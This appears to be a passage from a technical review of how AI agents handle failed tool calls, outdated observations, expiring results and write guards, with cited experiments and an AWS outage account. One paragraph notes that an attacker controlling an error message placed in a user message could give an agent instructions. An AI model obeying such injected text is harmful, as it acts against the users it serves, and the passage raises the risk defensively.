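For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the evidence supports keeping the failed call and adding a note in a new user message. For much smaller models, a description that omits the call's text is better, and the note used in C3 could do harm because it repeats the call's arguments. There is little reason to delete the failure without replacing it.

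### Does this apply to frontier models?

Neither paper tested frontier models, and Gumaan states this. Other experiments show that more capable models also differ in how they respond to failures, but those experiments did not vary the form of the notice.

*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) made 15% of valid calls return a timeout message. Claude Sonnet 5 immediately repeated 71.8% of these calls, GPT-5.4 47.3%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 38.9% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 12.9%. Gemini 3.5 Flash still solved an average of 4.85 of 5 tasks, so a low retry rate doesn't necessarily prevent success.

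Larger models also repeat calls exactly. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 3 Flash made the same call more than once in 45.5% of tasks on one dataset, and GPT-5 mini did so in 39.5%. The rates fell to about 6% when the models planned the whole task in advance and revised the plan after a failure.

The closest evidence on placement concerns reasoning errors. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, took a wrong arithmetic claim from a model's own reasoning and presented it again, unchanged, as a tool result or a user message. The models explicitly rejected the claim in this share of 30 problems:

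| Model | In its own reasoning | As a tool result | As a user message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 3% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 87% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% | 90% | 93% |

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 responded almost the same way whether the claim arrived as a tool result or from the user. If failed calls work the same way, moving an error into a user message may affect such models less than it affected the open models. Both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 were old by late 2026, and nobody has run the equivalent test for retries.

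### Why a retry notice is unsafe after a write

All the tools in the two main studies by Woo and colleagues were read-only, so unnecessary retries did no harm. Their software classifies messages such as "Gateway Timeout" as transient and tells the model that a retry should succeed, without checking whether the call changes anything.

A late commit, such as the deploying agent's delayed announcement, can produce the same error text as a timed-out lookup, so the agent would read advice to post again. Under C2, every model in the first study followed this advice every time. The more reliably a notice gets agents to retry, the more duplicates it will cause when the advice is wrong. The notice could also lead a careful model to skip a read-back it would otherwise have made, though no one has tested this.

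Woo and colleagues therefore recommend limiting retry guidance to calls that only read data or are safe to repeat. For all other calls, the notice should report only that the outcome is unknown.

Putting error text in a user message also creates a security risk. Models tend to give a user's words more authority than a tool's output, so an attacker who controls an error message could use it to give the agent instructions. Woo and colleagues mention this risk but do not test it.

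## What happens when an agent acts on an observation that is out of date?

An observation can be accurate when the agent reads it and wrong by the time the agent acts on it. Suppose an agent is booking a physiotherapy session for someone who has a meeting at 4 pm. It reads on the clinic's website that the 3 pm session is next to the office, checks this against the calendar and returns to the booking form. Meanwhile, the clinic moves the session to a branch across town. The form accepts the booking anyway, and the agent reports success.

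The website was correct when the agent read it, unlike a read-back that is too early to show an action's effect. Someone else made the later change, so the agent can't work it out by counting its own pending actions, as the agent adding servers could.

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) describe this as a gap between the time of check and the time of use. The agent reads a state in one tool call and acts on it in a later one, assuming that nothing has changed. They examined 66 benchmark tasks in banking, travel, office and chat software, all of which need at least two tool calls. They judged that in 56 of these tasks, a change between two calls could invalidate the agent's plan. This count does not measure how often such changes occur.

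If a record changes at random, once every *m* seconds on average, the chance that it changes at least once in the *g* seconds between an agent's observation and its action is 1 − e^(−*g*/*m*). For a record that changes once an hour on average, the chance is 0.06% for a two-second gap, 8% for five minutes and 63% for an hour.

### Reminding the agent or showing it the new value

In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a similar booking problem. The agent must combine information from emails, a calendar and a clinic portal to book a compatible session in at most 48 actions. The test program changes the session's location once, on the first booking request after the portal has displayed the old location. The portal doesn't announce the change, but the agent can reopen the original page at any time to find the new location.

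Claude Opus 5 attempted the same 16 tasks under three conditions, which differed only in what the portal displayed before the agent confirmed the booking:

| Displayed before confirmation | Correct bookings |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0 of 16 |
| A reminder to verify the session, with a link to its record | 2 of 16 |
| The same reminder and link, plus the current location | 15 of 16 |

The gain from displaying the location is clear even after correcting for the paper's 12 statistical tests (*p* = 0.003). The gain from the reminder alone could easily be due to chance. Only one of the 16 agents given only the reminder followed the link.

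A reminder leaves the agent to decide whether checking again is worth an action. Displaying the location removes that decision, reveals the conflict with what the agent read earlier and saves the steps of looking it up. The experiment can't separate these effects, but whichever matters most, developers should display the current value where the agent commits to the action, if the software has it. In Yang and colleagues' work with shell commands, an instruction to verify the goal made little difference, which also suggests that reminders are weak.

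But some agents check again without help. In a second set of tasks, the agent approved insurance claims, and the reimbursement limit changed after the agent had opened the policy. The correct amount was

approved = min(claimed − deductible, current limit).

For a $1,500 claim with a $200 deductible, a fall in the limit from $1,000 to $800 lowers the correct payment by $200. In one condition, the software displayed the current policy again before approval, but not the amount to pay. The numbers of correct approvals were:

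| Model | Policy not displayed again | Policy displayed again |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Without the extra display, Opus 5 requested the policy again after the change in all ten runs. Sonnet 5 did so in one run without the display and eight with it, so the display seems to have prompted a check as well as supplying the new limit. Sonnet 5's gain is significant on its own (*p* = 0.008) but not after correction for all the paper's tests, and Gemini's gain is not quite significant (*p* = 0.06).

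The same model therefore failed every unaided clinic booking and approved every claim correctly. The task wording may explain part of this difference, because the claims instruction mentions the policy in force at approval and the clinic instruction has no equivalent. Stating which fact must hold, and when, may work better than a general reminder to verify. Kadu and colleagues did not vary the wording within either task, so this is a guess.

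### Screens that change while the model thinks

Many agents operate desktop software through screenshots. The model receives a screenshot, takes several seconds to choose a click, then waits a fixed time before the next screenshot. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) defines three ways this timing can go wrong.

Let *s*(*t*) be the screen at time *t*. The agent takes a screenshot at *t*₀, carries out action *a* at *t*₁ and takes the next screenshot at *t*₂. Let *v*(*a*, *s*) be 1 if action *a* is valid on screen *s* and 0 otherwise, and let *t*ready be the time when the screen finishes responding to the action.

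- A *stale action* was valid on the screenshot but is no longer valid when the agent carries it out: *v*(*a*, *s*(*t*₀)) = 1 and *v*(*a*, *s*(*t*₁)) = 0. A click that was already wrong on the screenshot does not count.
- A *premature observation* comes before the screen is ready (*t*₂ < *t*ready), so the agent may see a half-loaded page.
- A *late observation* comes after the screen is ready (*t*₂ > *t*ready), so the agent has been idle for *t*₂ − *t*ready.

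With a longer fixed wait, an agent is less likely to observe a page before it is ready, but it loses more time when the page is ready early. Waiting until the page stops changing does not solve the problem, because a page can pause halfway through loading, and a page that is ready may keep changing if it shows a clock.

Su and colleagues' program, NightWatch, uses a small model with 0.8 billion parameters to watch the screen. The small model answers fixed questions, such as whether a dialog has appeared or whether the button that the agent is about to click is still there. Ordinary code compares the answers with thresholds and can intervene in three ways:

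1. It interrupts the main model's reasoning if a dialog, an error or a different page appears, and restarts the step from the current screen.
2. It discards a finished action if the target is no longer valid.
3. It takes the next screenshot as soon as the screen has settled.

To teach the small model when a screen has settled, the researchers used recordings in which the later frames show whether a pause lasted.

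In one game, the agent had to click a cyan swatch. The swatches rotated during the 5.8 seconds the model took to write the click, so the click would have hit an orange one. NightWatch discarded it, and the agent's next click was correct.

The researchers tested NightWatch on 100 tasks from OSWorld, where most screens change little on their own, and on 49 tasks from DynaCU-Bench, where web pages keep changing. With the model MiMo-V2.6-Flash and three runs per task, the results were:

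| | Fixed waits | NightWatch |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld: steps with a stale action | 17.4% | 8.3% |
| OSWorld: steps with a premature observation | 9.6% | 2.6% |
| OSWorld: total time per task | 666 s | 615 s |
| OSWorld: tasks solved | 66.3% | 68.0% |
| DynaCU-Bench: tasks solved | 39.5% | 44.2% |

NightWatch halved the share of stale actions on OSWorld, but success hardly changed. Many of those actions may have been easy to correct, since the agent gets a new screenshot after each one. The number of stale actions fell by roughly two or three per task, but NightWatch interrupted the model or discarded an action only about once every two tasks. Most of the reduction therefore probably came from better-timed screenshots, because a settled screen is less likely to change while the model generates its next action.

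NightWatch's gain on DynaCU-Bench is uncertain. Success varied by 4 to 5 points between runs. A second implementation of fixed waits solved only 33.3% of the tasks, and the gap between the two implementations is larger than NightWatch's gain over the first. With a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, NightWatch brought no gain there. The evidence that discarding actions prevents wrong clicks is stronger. Without discarding, the share of actions whose target had changed before execution rose from 3.6% to 15.9%.

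### When the screen changes faster than the model can respond

Restarting from a new screenshot helps only if that screenshot stays valid until the model has finished. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *GYM-ANYTHING-RT*, tested what happens when it doesn't, using 100 small games. In one, the player has to enter a code on a keyboard whose keys keep moving. The researchers could slow a game down or pause it while the model was thinking, without changing anything else. GPT-6 Astra solved these shares of the games:

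| Speed of the game | Low reasoning effort | Very high reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8% | 9% |
| 64 times slower | 42% | 57% |
| Paused while the model thinks | 58% | 75% |

Extra reasoning raised success by 17 points when the game paused for the agent, but by one point at normal speed. Longer reasoning can improve a decision, but it also means the screenshot is older by the time the agent acts. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 5% at normal speed. One of the researchers, who had not seen the games before, solved 9 of a sample of 20.

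When Astra could write and run code, its success rate at normal speed rose from 9% to 31%. For the moving keyboard, it wrote a script that found each key in a fresh screenshot and clicked it within 200 milliseconds. The model still decided what to do, but its thinking time no longer added to the delay between screenshot and click. This works only if the model can describe in advance what the script should look for.

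### Results that expire

Some results come with a deadline. A cloud storage service may issue a signed download link that works for ten minutes, for instance. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRACTBENCH*, define the period in which such a result is valid as

*t*issue ≤ *t* < *t*issue + τ,

where *t*issue is the time of issue and τ the lifetime. The agent must also pass the result on without changing a single character, because the service checks the signature.

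An expired link should be easier to handle than a moved appointment. If the agent knows how long the link lasts, it can finish any slow work before requesting it. If the link expires anyway, the service rejects it, so the agent can see that it needs a new one, whereas the booking form gave no sign that the agent's information was out of date.

Wang and colleagues tested 38 models on 33 tasks with a simulated clock and found frequent failures. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, succeeding in 77 of 99 runs. Newer versions were not always better. GPT-5 succeeded in 70 runs, GPT-5.1 in 48 and GPT-5.2 in 74. All of these models were behind the strongest ones by late 2026.

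The scores do not isolate the effect of expiry, because 24 of the 33 tasks combine time pressure with exact copying. GPT-5.1 failed additional tasks mainly because it did not preserve or supply the exact data, so its drop in score is weak evidence of how well it handles deadlines.

Wang and colleagues also let GPT-5.1 retry 42 failed runs. It recovered in 8 when told the correct type of failure, in 6 without a hint and in 5 with a misleading one. These differences are small, and the hints did not help with timing failures. The researchers point out that "you waited too long" gives the agent no next step. They suggest providing machine-readable expiry times. A harness could then replace an expired link before the agent tries to use it.

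### Why an earlier check is not enough

Checking again just before acting shortens the gap but doesn't close it. Lilienthal and Hong tested three defences with GPT-4o, an old model by late 2026:

- *Rewriting the user's request* to discourage plans that check first and act later reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53 out of 66.
- *Monitoring the sequence of tool calls* detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% of those in the agent's own plans. The monitor relied on the tools' descriptions and did not take the user's request into account.
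- *Merging the two tools into one* cut the average time between check and use from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds, because the model no longer had to read the first result before requesting the second action.

With all three defences, the share of executed runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. If these are shares of all 66 tasks, the difference is only about three tasks. The shorter gap is the more convincing result. For a record that changes once an hour on average, it lowers the chance of an accidental change during the gap from about 0.05% to 0.002%. It protects less against someone who times a change to fall within the gap.

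A check made too early caused a major outage at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, on October 19 and 20, 2025. No AI agent was involved. The failure began in DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses, and cut off access to a database service called DynamoDB. One program, the Planner, wrote new address plans, and three copies of another, the Enactor, applied them. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives this sequence:

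1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied. It then started updating the endpoints, the addresses at which customers reach the service, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner kept producing newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The second Enactor then started deleting plans much older than its own. At the same time, the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main endpoint in the region and overwrote the new plan with its old one.
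4. The clean-up deleted that old plan, which was now in use. This removed all the endpoint's addresses and left the system unable to apply any further plans.

The first Enactor's check was correct when it ran but badly out of date by the time of the overwrite. Each update was a transaction, so two Enactors could not leave an endpoint with a mixture of two plans. But the Enactor checked the plan's age only once, before the updates began. A check inside each update would probably have rejected the old plan.

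Engineers had to repair the DNS records by hand. DynamoDB was affected for almost three hours, and other AWS services were affected until the following afternoon. AWS disabled the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the fault.

The recovery ran into further timing problems. The system that manages AWS's physical servers needed a time-limited lease for each one, and so many leases had lapsed that attempts to renew them timed out. Later, automatic health checks tested new servers before their network settings had arrived, which in Su and colleagues' terms is a premature observation. Some of these checks failed even though the servers were healthy, so the system took working capacity out of service.

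### When is an outdated observation harmless?

A database can prevent changes between the check and the write by doing both in a single operation. The developer then has to decide which changes should block the write. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) give the example of a data snapshot that has passed validation and is at version 17. An agent decides to promote it to the official copy. Before the write, another program adds an audit entry, which raises the version to 18 but doesn't affect whether promotion is safe. If the snapshot had instead failed a new validation, the version would also be 18, but promoting it would be a mistake.

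The paper compares three guards:

- An *epoch guard* blocks the write if anything in the monitored system has changed.
- A *version guard* blocks it if the record that the agent read has changed in any way.
- A *predicate guard* blocks it only if a fact that the action depends on no longer holds, for example that the snapshot has passed validation.

Zheng and colleagues tested them on 16 operations in a PostgreSQL database, such as restarting jobs and granting access. The test program placed each change exactly between the read and the write. Of the 3,520 attempts per method, 1,600 involved a harmful change, 1,600 a harmless one and 320 no change. The percentages of all attempts were:

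| Method | Unsafe writes | Needless blocks | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write without checking | 45.5 | 0 | 54.5 |
| Check first, then write separately | 45.5 | 0 | 54.5 |
| Epoch guard | 0 | 45.5 | 29.0 |
| Version guard | 0 | 36.4 | 38.1 |
| Predicate guard | 0 | 0 | 74.4 |

The epoch guard blocked every attempt in which the change was harmless, and the version guard blocked 80% of them. The predicate guard blocked none of them and still prevented every unsafe write. The predicate guard had a higher share of safe completions than unchecked writes because the test also counts an attempt as a safe completion when the other program has already produced the desired state.

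A separate check before the write was no better than no check when the change happened between the two. When changes came at random times, the same method led to unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts, because the gap between check and write was very short. The AWS system also used a separate check and had a similar weakness, which became serious only when unusual delays lengthened the gap.

The needless blocks become a larger problem in a busy system. When 16 other programs were changing records and 70% of those changes were harmless, 33.5% of attempts completed safely with the version guard, compared with 77.8% with the predicate guard.

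But a predicate guard tests only the conditions someone has written down. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that the written conditions did not cover, such as another job starting to use a file the agent was about to delete. The predicate guard let all five through. The version guard stopped the three that changed the record itself but missed the two that changed only other tables.

To cover such a case, the researchers extended the deletion command to check whether any job used the file, but this failed in all 100 trials in which a job registered its use while the deletion was under way. The deletion was safe every time only when both programs had to acquire the same lock first. A version guard is therefore a reasonable choice when nobody can list the conditions with confidence, if the extra retries are acceptable.

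A version guard also needs the right version number. Unsafe writes resulted from 4.9% of decisions when the guard used the number the model wrote in its request, and from none when it used the software's own record of what the agent had read. Phi-4-mini gave a wrong number in 43.7% of its requests. If a wrong number happens to match the new version, the guard lets a harmful write through. The harness should therefore supply version numbers itself, as it should idempotency keys.

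### What should a blocked agent read?

After a block, the agent has to decide whether to try again. Zheng and colleagues tested four small open models in cases where a retry was never safe:

| Content of the notice | Agents that tried again |
|---|---|
| The version changed, with data from a copy that may be outdated | 48.2% |
| The version changed, with current data | 26.6% |
| A required condition failed, with current data | 5.2% |
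| Which condition failed, and its current value | 1.6% |

Current data alone was not enough for every model. Llama 3.2 3B still retried in 86.7% of cases when it had current data, but in only 4.6% when the notice named the failed condition. In the clinic test, Claude Opus 5 usually booked correctly once it saw the new location, without being told why the location mattered. Smaller models may need that explanation.

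The deploying agent would benefit from a predicate guard that posts the announcement only if version 2.4 is live, but the chat service can't check the checkout service's version as part of posting a message. Zheng and colleagues tested a similar split, with permissions in one service and the write in another, and 9.1% of attempts were unsafe because the permission had been withdrawn between the check and the write. The deploying agent can at best look up the live version immediately before posting, which leaves a short gap in which the version could change.

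### When fresh information made the result worse

Agents working in parallel constantly make one another's observations outdated. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) describes a version guard that covers several records at once. The system logs which version of each shared record an agent has read. If any of those records has changed by the time the agent writes, the system rejects the write and the agent has to read again.

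In one test, four agents designed a data pipeline, each writing one part and reading all four. With the guard off, 590 of 639 writes relied on at least one outdated part. S-Bus accepted no such writes when the guard was on. Khan did not measure whether relying on outdated parts made the designs worse.

Another experiment did examine quality, and runs with outdated information were judged corrupted less often, the opposite of what Khan expected. Four GPT-4o-mini agents worked on programming tasks by writing to a single shared record. In the "fresh" runs, they kept reading the current record. In the "stale" runs, an agent stopped reading it after the fifth step and continued from a copy saved at the start. An AI judge found the final result corrupted in 40.6% of 500 fresh runs and 29.1% of 499 stale runs (*p* = 0.0002).

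Khan's explanation is that agents reading the same current state all propose patches for the same next problem, and these patches overlap. An agent with an old copy works on an earlier part of the task, so its patch is less likely to duplicate the others. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly. The results also varied by task. Agents with a current copy did worse on 10 of the 20 tasks, better on 6 and equally well on 4. Khan had not checked the judge's assessments of corruption against human assessments.

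Two more experiments support the idea that the shared record was the problem. When each agent had its own record, the judge rated all 600 runs coherent, whether or not S-Bus enforced fresh reads. When four agents wrote to one record about an investment portfolio, a patient or a software interface, the judge found contradictions in all 90 runs with enforcement and 77 of 90 without it.

Enforcement made these agents read the record again and resubmit their changes, so more of their conflicting proposals ended up in it. One agent might set the share of equities to 65%, and the next might change it to 60%. Even if both had read the latest version, nothing in it would determine which figure to keep. Khan therefore recommends that agents that share a record take turns.
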